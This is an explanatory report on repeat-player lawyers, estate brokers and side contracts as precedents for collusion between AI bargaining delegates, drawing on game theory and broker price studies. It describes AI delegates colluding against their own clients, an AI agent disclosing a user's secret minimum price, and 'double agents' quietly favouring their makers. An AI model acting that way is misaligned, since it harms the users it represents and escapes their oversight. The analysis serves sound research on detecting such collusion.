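# Repeat-player lawyers, brokers and courtroom workgroups as precedents for collusion between AI delegates

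## Agents, clients and what counts as collusion between agents

People who sell a house, claim compensation for an injury or answer a criminal charge usually leave the bargaining to an estate agent or a lawyer, who deals with another professional acting for the other side. Economists call the person who hands over the task the principal, or client, and have long studied how the interests of the person hired can differ from the principal's. "Delegate" is a convenient word for whoever does the bargaining, human or machine, because "agent" already names both a trade and a kind of software.

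When two clients each act through a delegate, the clients typically meet once, over one house or one claim, while the delegates may have met many times before and expect to meet again. A client can lose money because of a bad arrangement with his own delegate or because of the relationship between the two delegates. Only the second kind of loss is a precedent for collusion.

AI systems now do some of this work. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes products that dispute bills by phone for a customer, or call small businesses to ask about prices for someone searching online. Users give these products much the same things that clients give a lawyer, which *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI bargaining agents, lists as authority to bind the user, private information and a stake in the outcome. Both sides of a deal can have an AI delegate. In Anthropic's *Project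 Deal* (2026), copies of Claude models acted for 69 employees buying and selling their belongings, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to approve them.

Dealings of this kind are too recent to have left a long record of the same AI delegates meeting repeatedly, but lawyers and brokers have left such a record in house sales, civil claims and the criminal courts. AI developers are looking to the same professions for guidance. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome, and that it is weighing how suspicious an AI agent should be of other AI agents. Colliander adds that Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), on a later experiment in which employees' AI agents traded books, draws a comparison with American stockbrokers,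 who must seek the best available price. That rule covers a broker's duty to a client but leaves open what two brokers may come to owe each other.

### An invented house sale

Suppose a woman wants to sell her house and will take no less than $400,000. A buyer is willing to pay up to $420,000. These limits are called their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, and determines how they split a fixed total gain of $20,000. Each client has an agent who earns 2.5% of the sale price, and neither client knows the other's limit.

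The two agents have done a dozen deals together. The seller's agent believes, correctly, that another week of bargaining would bring $412,000. The buyer's agent asks to close on Friday at $407,000, and the seller's agent agrees, expecting a favor in return in some later sale. The seller loses $5,000. Her agent loses $125 in commission but saves a week of work. The buyer's agent gets a fee of $10,175 and has a happy client. The seller is happy too, because she got $7,000 more than her minimum and has no way of knowing that she could have got $412,000.

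In this one sale the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. A few months later the same two agents meet over another house, with new clients, and the other agent returns the favour by giving away $5,000 of a client's money. That money goes to one of the new clients, so it does nothing to make up the first seller's loss.

Conduct of this kind is delegate collusion: two delegates on opposite sides act in a way that benefits them or their relationship and leaves at least one of their own principals worse off. Computer scientists work with a broader idea. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an existing definition on which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. In delegate collusion the victim is a client of one of the colluders. (Where one agent or firm acts for both sides, an arrangement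 known as dual agency, there is no second delegate to collude with, though the client may suffer all the same.)

Researchers disagree about whether collusion requires communication. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* requires it, whether explicit or implicit, and classes agents that do not communicate as merely coordinating or cooperating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with those of other organisations, also counts tacit collusion, in which agents converge by observing each other's actions. The two estate agents might have agreed their bargain by telephone, or the seller's agent might have remembered a favour from last year. The seller loses $5,000 either way, which is a good reason for the definition not to require a spoken agreement.

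### Repeat players and one-shot clients

The distinction between one-shotters and repeat players comes from *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) by Marc Galanter, an American law professor. Galanter wanted to know when lawsuits could shift resources towards the weaker party, and began by sorting the parties by how often they went to court. One-shotters, such as a spouse in a divorce, a person hurt in a car crash or the accused in a criminal case, go only occasionally. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, finance companies and prosecutors, fight many similar cases over time. Galanter treated this as a continuum, with the professional criminal somewhere in the middle.

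Galanter's ideal-type repeat player has been through similar litigation and expects more of it, has little at stake in any single case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A destitute alcoholic whom the police keep bringing back to court meets only the first condition, so he is not a repeat player in the full sense and gets few of the benefits. An insurer gets far more. It knows what is coming and can draft its paperwork accordingly, it is on familiar terms with court staff, and its threats are credible because it has a reputation to keep up. It can also accept an occasional heavy loss if its approach produces better results over many cases.

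Galanter mentions in a footnote that one-shotters have an advantage of their own. A person who will never meet the opponent again can fight as hard as he likes without fear of reprisal. Hiring a lawyer may remove this advantage, because the lawyer will meet the opponent again. Galanter observed that lawyers are themselves repeat players, and that a lawyer whose clients come and go has a permanent "client" in "the forum, the opposite party, or the intermediary who supplies clients".

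Everything that follows about delegates starts from that remark, but it is a small part of an essay mostly about the parties themselves, and Galanter described the whole essay as speculative and tentative. In *A Classic at 25* (1999), a comment on the essay and on studies it had inspired, Richard Lempert objected that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important to litigation. Galanter's essay provides useful terms and a well-argued reason to suspect that lawyers and brokers sacrifice their clients' interests for each other's sake, but showing that they do so requires separate evidence.

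### Four routes to client harm

A delegate who weighs pay against effort can hurt the client without the other side's help or knowledge. This is a one-sided agency problem. The seller's agent would earn $125 for a further week of bargaining, and may well decide to spend the week on another house. Lawyers have the same incentive to stop early. Galanter cites a finding by Douglas Rosenthal that, for all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer loses money by preparing a case thoroughly instead of settling it early.

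AI delegates can also fail their users when no fee is involved and the delegate on the other side has done nothing to cause the failure. In an example from Li and Shi, the owner of a used car tells her AI agent to ask $15,000, accept no less than $12,000 and keep that minimum secret. The agent reveals the minimum as soon as the buyer asks, then accepts an offer of $11,500. Li and Shi attribute such failures to training that leaves a model inclined to defer to whomever it is talking to. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry about "double agents", AI systems that appear to serve the user while quietly favouring the company that built them or an advertiser.

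In the invented house sale, the agents collude by trading favours. One makes a concession at his client's expense and expects a favour in return in a later deal. Such favours cost the agent little. Here the seller's agent bore $125 of the cost and the seller bore the rest. No contract requires the other agent to return the favour. Economists explain why he might with the repeated-game model, in which people keep an unwritten bargain because they expect to deal with each other again.

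Whether it is wrong for a lawyer to trade one case against another depends on who owns the cases. Galanter points out that it may be good strategy for an insurance company's lawyer, but that the profession condemns it as unethical in a lawyer who acts for accident victims. An insurer that gives way on one claim can make up the loss on the next, whereas an accident victim whose claim is traded away gets nothing from another victim's gain.

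A delegate may also depend on the counterpart, or on an institution, for future work. If the seller's agent gets a third of her customers through referrals from the other agent's firm, she may go easy on him to protect those referrals, without expecting any particular favour in return. Unlike an exchange of favours, which both sides must eventually contribute to, this dependence can stay one-sided for an entire career. Galanter's example is the criminal defence lawyer, who has to stay on cooperative terms with the people who run the court. He also quotes Jerome Carlin's observation that big-city lawyers who receive their clients through a broker care more about pleasing the broker than about satisfying the client.

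The last route is routine. People who handle the same sort of case every day settle into a going rate, the customary price, settlement or sentence for that type of case, without anyone having to give anything up for anyone else. In criminal courts these people are the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, whom researchers call the courtroom workgroup. In the house sale, both estate agents assume that houses on that street fetch about $407,000, and neither considers what the new roof is worth. Galanter quotes Jerome Carlin and Jan Howard on the conditions that encourage such habits among lawyers with poorer clients: the client's problem will not recur and the fee is small, so the lawyer processes cases in bulk and spends little time on each. A client with an ordinary case may lose nothing by this, but a client with an unusual case also gets the going rate.

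### The equally able stranger

These routes can produce the same price and leave clients equally satisfied, so telling them apart requires asking whether the client would have done better if the same delegate had faced an equally able stranger.

Keeping the delegate the same holds constant what he brings to any deal, such as his fee, skill and appetite for work. The stranger has no pair history with him, meaning no earlier dealings, and no prospect of later ones. The stranger must also be as able as the familiar opponent, because delegates who meet often tend to be busy and experienced. If the stranger were a novice, we would mistake the familiar opponent's greater skill for friendliness between the two delegates.

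In the house sale as described, the answer is yes, because the seller's agent would have held out against a stranger and got the seller her extra $5,000. But if the agent would have taken $407,000 from anybody, since $125 is poor pay for a week's work, then the seller lost the same amount through a one-sided problem, and the agents' acquaintance played no part. Similarly, the AI agent that disclosed the car owner's minimum would presumably have disclosed it to the next buyer as well.

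Dependence and routine are harder to classify. A defence lawyer who relies on a particular court's goodwill will be just as careful with a prosecutor who arrived there yesterday, so the fair comparison is with a court where the lawyer is unknown. A going rate that holds across a city will also stay the same when the counterpart changes, because the new one applies it too. The client may well be worse off for it, but the cause is the custom of the trade, not the pair's history. A routine counts as evidence about relationships only if particular delegates, or the regulars of a particular court, have worked it out among themselves.

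Showing that a client would have done better if her agent had faced a stranger does not prove collusion, which also requires some benefit to both agents or to their relationship. For example, a buyer's agent may have learned from past dealings to tell when the seller's agent is bluffing, and may use that knowledge to get a lower price. The seller is worse off because the agents know each other, but her agent gains nothing from the familiarity and is harmed by it too.

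Familiarity can help the client too. A delegate with a reputation for keeping promises may get terms that a newcomer would not, and Galanter counts personal familiarity among what a specialist lawyer can offer a one-shot client. Its effect is hard to measure, though, because nobody can run the same deal twice. Researchers have to compare pairs who know each other with pairs who do not, and hope that the deals are otherwise alike.

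### Quick and friendly settlements

Speed or warmth between opposing delegates is not in itself evidence of harm. The seller lost by closing on Friday at $407,000 only because the buyer was certain to pay $412,000. Had there been an even chance that the buyer would walk away and leave her to sell at $400,000, holding out would have been worth $406,000 on average, and taking the quick $407,000 would have been good advice. Many clients would accept rather less than the average to avoid the gamble. Galanter expected one-shotters to be cautious in this way, because the more a single case matters to someone, the more likely that person is to guard against the worst result. An insurer, with many cases, can aim for the best average result.

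Tone is a poor guide as well. Some participants in Project Deal told their AI agents to be pleasant, and others told them to drive a hard bargain. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had asked for more in the first place. In the later book-trading experiment, by Colliander's account, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher than the more considerate ones on a scale from 0 to 1. These were small markets among colleagues, with little at stake, and an injury claim may work differently, but the results suggest that politeness to the other side need not hurt the client much.

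A client's satisfaction also doesn't show that the agent served them well. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, each participant had either a stronger or a weaker Claude model, assigned at random. Anthropic calculated that the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, and the average was 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker model's.

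## Theory of repeated meetings between agents

Galanter observed that a lawyer whose clients come and go has a lasting interest in the people on the other side. Later writers asked how this interest would affect what lawyers and brokers do, and they disagree about whether it harms clients. The best-known account in law starts from the hope that it helps them.

### Litigation as a prisoner's dilemma

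*Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) begins with a lawsuit without lawyers. Two people, Able and Baker, are fighting over $100. Each has some information that helps his case and some that hurts it, and each simultaneously hands the judge and the opponent a sealed envelope. A party cooperates by putting all his information in the envelope and defects by leaving out whatever hurts his case. If he defects, his opponent has to spend $15 to extract part of what he left out.

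If both cooperate, the judge gives each of them $50. If both defect, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15 and keeps only $35. If Able alone defects, the judge sees all of Baker's weaknesses and only some of Able's, and awards Able $70 and Baker $30. Baker has spent $15, so he keeps only $15.

| | Baker cooperates | Baker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Able cooperates | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
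| Able defects | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

Able does better by defecting whether Baker is open ($70 rather than $50) or defects ($35 rather than $15). The same is true for Baker, so both defect, and each ends up with $15 less than if both had been open. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract to disclose everything would solve the problem if a court could enforce it. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that a court often could, because a judge who has never seen the files can't easily tell a thorough search from an evasive one. The many rounds of requests and motions in a lawsuit don't help either. People who expect to keep meeting can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate, but both sides can see roughly when a lawsuit will end. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on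 back to the beginning.

### Hiring a lawyer with a reputation

Able and Baker will probably never sue each other again, but their lawyers will have other cases. Suppose some lawyers are known for cooperating in lawsuits and others, whom Gilson and Mnookin call gladiators, for fighting over everything. Suppose also that each client reveals his choice of lawyer before the case begins, can switch for free once he sees whom the other has hired, and cannot switch later.

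Able now risks nothing by hiring a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, each gets $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able replaces his own lawyer with another gladiator and gets the $35 he would have got anyway. The two lopsided outcomes in the table are no longer possible. The clients escape the dilemma by hiring lawyers who can make a promise that the clients could not.

These assumptions are fairly close to real practice. The plaintiff's lawyer signs the complaint that opens the case, so the defendant immediately learns who the lawyer is. Changing lawyers is cheap at that stage but expensive later, when the client would have to pay a new lawyer to learn the case.

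The lawyer keeps the promise because clients pay extra for a cooperative reputation, and he would lose it if he turned combative halfway through a case. In the table, Able would gain $20 if his lawyer defected against a cooperating Baker, so $20 is the most he would offer as a bribe. The lawyer will refuse as long as his reputation is worth more than that. Somebody also has to notice a breach, and the opposing lawyer is well placed to do so. He may be unable to prove it in court, but he only has to be sure of it himself and tell his colleagues.

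Gilson and Mnookin looked for such lawyers among divorce specialists in California. Mnookin talked to 20 of them at a retreat, and in-depth interviews followed with five members of the Northern California chapter of an elite association. The five knew the other members from past cases and largely agreed on who was cooperative and who was not. The cooperative ones exchanged documents informally with each other, rarely insisted on formal questioning of witnesses, and sent clients who wanted revenge to somebody else. Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive. It consists of lawyers' descriptions of themselves and each other, and it doesn't show how their clients fared. (Mnookin and Rachel Croson later tested the theory in a laboratory.)

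This kind of cooperation needs a small community, because lawyers learn each other's habits by meeting repeatedly, which becomes harder as the profession grows. The largest American law firm grew from 169 lawyers in 1968 to 1,662 in 1993, a period in which commercial litigators complained of growing hostility. Gilson and Mnookin also cite a 1980 study of Chicago by Wayne Brazil, who found that lawyers who regularly faced each other did less to obstruct the exchange of evidence. They expected to meet again and knew that an opponent they mistreated could retaliate later. The same fear of retaliation could also enforce an exchange of favours at the clients' expense.

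### When the reputation works against the client

A lawyer who guards a reputation over many cases will sometimes refuse to use a lawful tactic that would help the current client. Once Able's case is under way, for example, defecting would bring Able another $20, but his lawyer won't do it. Able has little reason to complain, because he would have ended up with $35 without a lawyer who could be trusted to refuse.

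That defence works only if the case is a prisoner's dilemma, and some cases are not. During the 1970s a defendant who lost a contract case in New York paid at most 6% interest for the time before judgment, while market rates climbed from 10.5% in late 1974 to 21.5% six years later. A company that owed money could profit from every month of delay, even if both sides fought over everything. A cooperative lawyer who ended such a case quickly would have helped the creditor and cost his own client money.

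Gilson and Mnookin also describe a lawyer whose client told him in the middle of a case to stop cooperating with the other side. The lawyer said "en garde" to opposing counsel, who then knew to protect himself. The warning saved the lawyer's reputation, but it made the client's new strategy less effective and may have breached the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. It comes close to delegate collusion as defined earlier, because it put the relationship between the two lawyers ahead of the client's interests. Gilson and Mnookin would address this problem by letting a client agree at the outset that the lawyer may withdraw if the client later wants to defect.

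The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out to Gilson and Mnookin another weakness, which arises when clients choose their lawyers. A client who can't tell a gladiator from a cooperative lawyer has to ask her own lawyer which kind the other side has hired. If he truthfully answers that it is a gladiator, she will replace him with a gladiator of her own, so he has an incentive to lie. This is a one-sided agency problem. Gilson and Mnookin expect concern for his reputation to restrain him, because a client who gets the worst result in the table will probably realise that he misled her.

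The theory is weakest when both lawyers cheat together. Each client depends on his own lawyer to report misconduct by the other lawyer, so if the two agree to drag out the case, nobody is left to report it. Gilson and Mnookin call this a conspiracy of agents and expect it to take the form of needless conflict, because lawyers who bill by the hour earn more from a long fight. When the clients, Able and Baker, both defect, they spend a total of $30 that they could have saved, and if all of it goes on legal fees, their lawyers are $30 better off.

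The two estate agents in the invented house sale colluded by going easy on each other, because an agent on commission is paid when the deal closes and can save work by closing early. These lawyers are paid by the hour, so they would collude by fighting, which lets them bill more hours. Hostility between opposing lawyers therefore doesn't show that they are serving their clients.

Gilson and Mnookin think large law firms make such a conspiracy less likely. A firm has more reputation to lose than a lawyer working alone, so it has more reason to supervise its members. Its corporate clients also usually employ their own lawyers, who can recognise needless work. But many firms divide profits according to the hours each partner bills, which gives each partner a reason to prolong a case even if it damages the firm.

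### Side contracts in a hierarchy

The lawyer in this theory is partly an inspector, who watches the other lawyer on the client's behalf. The economist Jean Tirole had already studied what happens when an inspector makes a deal with the person being inspected. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper published in a journal in 1986, describes an organisation with three levels. A worker at the bottom produces something, a supervisor in the middle learns how well the worker is doing, and a principal at the top has to rely on the supervisor's report.

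In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts and the supervisor tests a sample of them for faults. The principal can see only that the parts have arrived. If he can also see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, he can solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults.

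Now suppose that the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. As an invented example, say the worker loses $10 for each reported fault and the supervisor has found five, so an honest report would cost the worker $50. If the supervisor reports no faults, the two can split that $50, and the fixed wage gives the supervisor no reason to refuse his share. Economists call such an agreement a side contract. In Tirole's example, it means that the principal can't buy honest information at any price and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

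Tirole calls this example extreme. If the principal eventually gets some independent sign of quality, such as customers returning faulty parts, he can make the supervisor's pay depend on it and recover part of the benefit of supervision.

Side contracts need another means of enforcement because neither party can sue over a bribe. Tirole thinks the hidden payments are mostly non-monetary and that long relationships help enforce them. On this view, long relationships have both benefits and drawbacks for an organisation, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments rotate civil servants between posts. It may also explain why so many organisations run on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion to use in such bargains.

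A supervisor can also collude without writing a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover the case where the worker and supervisor agree in advance that the worker will pay the supervisor not to monitor. A lawyer could do the same by never requesting the document that would embarrass the other side, and a client who later read the whole file would find nothing untrue in it.

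Tirole's model doesn't fit opposing delegates exactly. In the model, the worker and the supervisor have the same employer, who sets their pay, while a client sets only her own lawyer's fee. She is therefore in a weaker position than that employer. Collusion is also easier to hide from her, because the other lawyer can repay a favour by giving way in somebody else's case six months later, and she would have no reason to look at that case's file.

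### Brokers who refuse to work with price cutters

Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery (2025), in *Collusion in Brokered Markets*, show that collusion can survive in a trade with many members, even though any two of them meet less often as the trade grows. They set out to explain why American estate agents' commissions have stayed high when the trade is easy to enter and no group of large firms dominates it. A 2019 working-paper version puts the typical fee at 6% of the sale price, split equally between the buyer's and seller's agents.

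In the working paper's model, agents first announce what they charge buyers and sellers. Clients then choose their agents, and then each agent decides which other agents to work with. A sale happens only if the buyer's and seller's agents are willing to deal with each other. Each buyer has exactly one house that suits her, and each agent can represent only a limited share of the buyers or sellers.

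The agents keep fees high by refusing to work with any agent who charges less. In an example from Hatfield and colleagues, a sale is worth 3 units to the buyer and 5 to the seller, and one agent can represent at most a fifth of the buyers and a sixth of the sellers. The agents have no costs of their own, so ordinary competition would drive fees to zero. Even with a very large number of agents, however, the highest fees they can sustain are close to 1.67 for the buyer and 5 for the seller, which together take about 6.67 of the 8 units that each sale creates.

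A price cutter fails because clients know that other agents will shun him. A buyer who pays the usual 1.67 gains 1.33 from her purchase. If she goes to the price cutter, she can reach only the houses he represents, which are at most a sixth of the total. To make up for the lower chance of finding a house, she would have to gain 8 from a purchase. The house is worth only 3 to her, so the agent would have to pay her 5 to buy it. He can charge the seller no more than 5, so he would make nothing.

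Other agents must also be willing to shun the price cutter, giving up the fee they could earn by working with him today to protect later profits. If all of them refuse, they keep charging profitable fees and excluding him. If anyone deals with him, fees fall to cost and stay there. Whether the later profits outweigh today's fee depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar due next period. In the model, refusing is worthwhile whenever δ is at least one half, meaning that next period's dollar is worth at least 50 cents now.

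The number of agents does not affect this calculation. When there are more of them, each has a smaller share of the future profits to protect, but each also has less to gain by dealing with the price cutter. This result depends on the agents being able to refuse to work with the price cutter. If they could only threaten to cut their own fees in response, then with δ at 0.75 and the same capacities, collusion would fail with more than 24 agents.

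Small brokers may be the most likely to go along with collusion. *Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, 2023) explains that an agent with few clients has a rival on the other side of almost every sale, so being shunned by rivals would badly damage her business. Splitting large firms into small ones could therefore make collusion easier. *Collusion in Markets with Syndication* (Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about share offerings, where the winning bank invites competitors to help carry out the offering.

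Barry and colleagues point to a US Department of Justice investigation, which found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange had colluded over prices for years, even though Apple shares alone had more than fifty dealers. They do not claim that the mechanism in their model caused high prices in any particular market. The model shows that high fees can exist in a crowded market, but not that collusion explains the 6% commission.

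It also applies only where good matches are scarce. If many houses would suit a buyer, a shunned agent could serve her well enough from his own list and attract her with a small discount. This is one reason Hatfield and colleagues would not expect ride-hailing firms to sustain high prices by shunning each other. A ban on rebates makes it harder for a price cutter to attract buyers. In 2019, ten American states prohibited agents from sharing their commission with the buyer. Under such a ban, the price cutter in the example could not pay her the 5 units she would need.

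Clients on both sides pay for this form of collusion, but it doesn't depend on the history of any particular pair of agents. Two agents who have never met charge the same high fees as two old friends, so replacing a familiar counterpart with an equally able stranger would make no difference to the client. The collusion would show in how agents treat a discounter. An agent who steers his buyer away from a discounter's listing may make her miss the one house that suited her.

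### A model of exchanged favours

None of these theories quite covers the bargain in the invented house sale, where one agent gave way on price, expecting the other to do the same for him later. The simple model below illustrates that bargain and is original to this report.

Two delegates meet once per period, each time with new clients. A coin toss decides which of them can do the other a favour. The giver loses k and the receiver gains g. If either ever refuses, the favours stop for good.

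The delegate whose turn it is to give has to weigh k against what he can expect later. In each future period he has an even chance of receiving g and an even chance of paying k, so on average he gains (g − k)/2. One dollar in every period, starting with the next, is worth δ/(1 − δ) dollars today. Granting the favour therefore pays when

k ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (g − k)/2

Rearranged, this says that δ must be at least 2k/(g + k).

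The favour costs the delegate k = sL + pF. The client loses L, and the delegate bears a share s of that loss through his commission. He also faces a chance p of a penalty F, which may be a fine or the loss of future business.

Suppose an estate agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price after his firm takes its share. Giving away $5,000 of his client's money as a favour to the other agent costs him $75 in commission. A 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty adds an expected $100, so k is $175. If the favour saves the other agent $400 worth of work, the average gain per period is $112.50 and δ must be at least about 0.61.

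That condition is fairly easy to meet. If the agents discount the future only because they might not meet again, a δ of 0.61 means they expect about 1.6 more deals with each other. Each favour makes the two of them $225 better off in total and costs a client $5,000.

Modest changes in the figures can make the bargain much harder to sustain:

| Change to the example | Cost of the favour (k) | Lowest δ at which it pays |
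|---|---|---|
| None | $175 | 0.61 |
| Agent keeps 2.5% of the price | $225 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a penalty is 2% | $275 | 0.81 |
| Penalty is $40,000 | $475 | No value is high enough |

The last row might describe an agent whose client is a property developer with dozens of houses still to sell. The favour would then cost more than the $400 it is worth to the other agent, so both agents would lose on average by trading favours, however patient they are. The same happens if the agent's share of the price reaches 6%. A lawyer who takes a third of what the client recovers would lose almost $1,700 in fees by giving away $5,000.

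When the inequality holds, favours are possible but not certain. Two delegates who have never exchanged favours may never start, since neither gains by making a concession that the other won't return. Misunderstandings can also end the exchange. A delegate whose client has no room to give way may seem to be refusing. If one favour in ten goes unrecognised and ends the arrangement, the lowest workable δ in the first example rises from 0.61 to 0.68. Gilson and Mnookin describe the same danger among lawyers who cooperate until the other side stops. One lawyer mistakes a reasonable objection for an attack, and each then retaliates against the other's last move.

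The bargain also fails when agents know which meeting will be their last, for the same reason that cooperation breaks down within a lawsuit. An agent who is about to retire can't repay a favour, so he shouldn't expect to receive one. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that retirement matters much in practice, because a lawyer who has spent a career cooperating comes to see himself as cooperative. Agents may likewise keep trading favours out of habit after it stops being in their interest.

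### What the records should show

The favour model depends on future meetings, but sales and court records cover only past ones. However, two delegates who have met often are more likely to meet again, and each has had time to learn whether the other returns favours. If favours are common, clients should do worse the more often the two delegates have met, provided that the delegates are equally able and the cases are alike.

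Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyers would benefit their clients wherever openness saves money. A fair test for collusion therefore has to count legal fees and delay as well as the price or settlement. A client who accepts $5,000 less may still be better off if a quick agreement saves $8,000 in fees. Where delegates bill by the hour, collusion could show up as unusually long cases between familiar opponents instead of unusually generous settlements.

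Clients should suffer less harm when they can observe more, because the delegate is then more likely to be penalized. A company with its own lawyers should suffer less than an accident victim, and a seller who can look up what similar houses sold for should suffer less than one who can't. Harm should also fall when the client has repeat business to take elsewhere, and when the delegate has a larger stake in the result, as when a broker sells his own house and bears any loss in full.

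These last three predictions can't identify collusion by themselves. A broker who is acting alone and wants a quick sale will also behave better if the client is watching, may come back, or has given him a bigger share of the price. Pair history separates the two explanations, and its effect should be greatest where the client sees little and will not return, and the delegate has almost no stake in the result.

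## Prices brokers get for their own homes and for clients' homes

According to the theory, a delegate should bargain harder when he keeps more of the money. Estate agents can be used to test this because they sometimes sell their own homes. An agent keeps all of an extra $1,000 on his own house, but only about $15 of it on a client's. If the two houses are otherwise alike, the difference in price is an estimate of how much the client loses because her agent keeps so little of any increase.

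Comparing the prices brokers get for their own homes and for clients' homes is difficult because the houses need to be otherwise alike. Economists have argued about how to do this since 2005, and their estimates of the price gap have shrunk by more than half.

### The reward for waiting a week

The best-known study, *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005), begins with the terms on which American agents work. The seller's agent personally keeps about 1.5% of the price, a quarter of the usual 6% commission, but takes on much of the expense and work of selling the house, such as advertising, holding open houses and showing buyers around.

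The agent keeps 1.5% of any increase in the sale price. If keeping the house on the market costs him $200 a week, including his time, he needs another week to raise the price by $200 ÷ 0.015, or $13,333, just to break even. Even if he knew for certain that a buyer would offer $13,333 more next week, he would gain nothing by waiting. The owner of a $300,000 house would gain $12,533 after commission, which is more than 4% of the house's value. Economists have long worried about the incentives of sharecroppers, who typically keep half of any extra crop they grow, a much larger share than the agent's.

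An owner who knows all this still follows her agent's advice, and Levitt and Syverson explain why with a theory of advice by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The agent knows far more than she does about what the house could fetch, and he too would rather have a high price than a low one, so she does better by following his slanted advice than by guessing. But he would describe any offer he wanted her to accept as excellent, so she learns only whether he recommends it, not how good it is. As a result, she sometimes accepts an offer that she would have refused if she had known what he knew.

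If this account is right, agents should take longer to sell their own homes than their clients' homes, and get higher prices. Both differences should be larger where agents know much more than their clients.

### Sales in the Chicago suburbs

Levitt and Syverson tested these predictions with records from the Multiple Listing Service of Northern Illinois, a database in which agents tell each other about homes for sale. They used 98,038 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 in which the agent was selling his or her own home.

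Agents' homes sold for $48,445 more than other homes on the same block, but they were also larger and newer, with more bathrooms and fireplaces. Once Levitt and Syverson adjusted for size, city and year, the gap was 4.8%. It fell to 4.2% when they added age, style, materials and amenities, to 3.8% when they added keywords from the agents' written descriptions, and to 3.7% when they compared homes on the same block. On the median house, which sold for $208,000, 3.7% is about $7,700. Agents' homes also spent 9.5 more days on the market, about 10% longer than the average. Levitt and Syverson (2008) report the same differences in price and time on the market in the journal version.

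Levitt and Syverson also compared each agent's own sales with the same agent's sales for clients, because agents who sell their own homes might be better at the job than other agents. The agents' own homes still sold for 2.9% more and stayed on the market 6.5 days longer.

They then looked at whether the gap was larger where clients knew less. An owner on a block of nearly identical houses can learn a lot from her neighbours' sale prices, but on a varied block she depends more on her agent. Owners also became better informed during the 1990s, when the *Chicago Tribune* began to publish sale prices on its website.

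| Group of sales | Agents' extra price | Agents' extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| Blocks in between | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| 1992–1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| 1996–1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The price gap follows the predicted pattern in both halves of the table. The time differences follow it less closely, and the two smallest, 5.1 and 2.5 days, could easily be due to chance.

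The gap could also arise because agents have better taste than their clients, look after their homes better, or work harder to sell their own homes. Levitt and Syverson reject these explanations because attractive and well-marketed homes should sell faster, but agents' homes sold more slowly.

Clients would have to be extremely impatient to accept the lower price for the sake of a quicker sale. Someone who gives up 3.7% of the price to sell 9.5 days sooner is discounting the future at 140% a year. At 20% a year, which is already high, avoiding the delay would justify giving up only about 0.5% of the price, leaving 3.2% unexplained. Levitt and Syverson also doubt that agents are more willing than their clients to take risks, since a fall in house prices would hurt an agent's income as well as the value of their home. Neither patience nor willingness to take risks would explain why the price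 gap was larger on blocks where the houses varied more.

### Condominiums and the Stanford campus

Ronald Rutherford, Thomas Springer and Abdullah Yavas published a similar finding in 2005. Agents in their study sold their own homes for 4.5% to 7.0% more than comparable homes, with the preferred estimates near the bottom of that range, according to the review *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets* (Broxterman and Zhou, 2022). In 2007 they repeated the comparison with condominiums, which vary less than houses, and found a gap of 3.0% to 7.0%. Agents' condominiums took 3% longer to sell, but the 2005 study had found no significant difference in time to sale. The 2005 result is a problem for Levitt and Syverson, whose case against the other explanations depends on agents' homes taking longer to sell.

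None of these comparisons shows whether a seller would be better off without an agent. A client may lose 3.7% because her agent is in a hurry and still gain more than that from his knowledge of the market. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) examines the net effect of hiring a broker for homes on Stanford University land. Stanford owns the land under roughly 800 homes, which only faculty and some senior staff may buy. It runs a free listing service that nearly all sellers use, whether or not they hire a broker. Elsewhere, hiring a broker was usually the only way to get a home into the main database, so the broker's value was hard to separate from the value of the listing.

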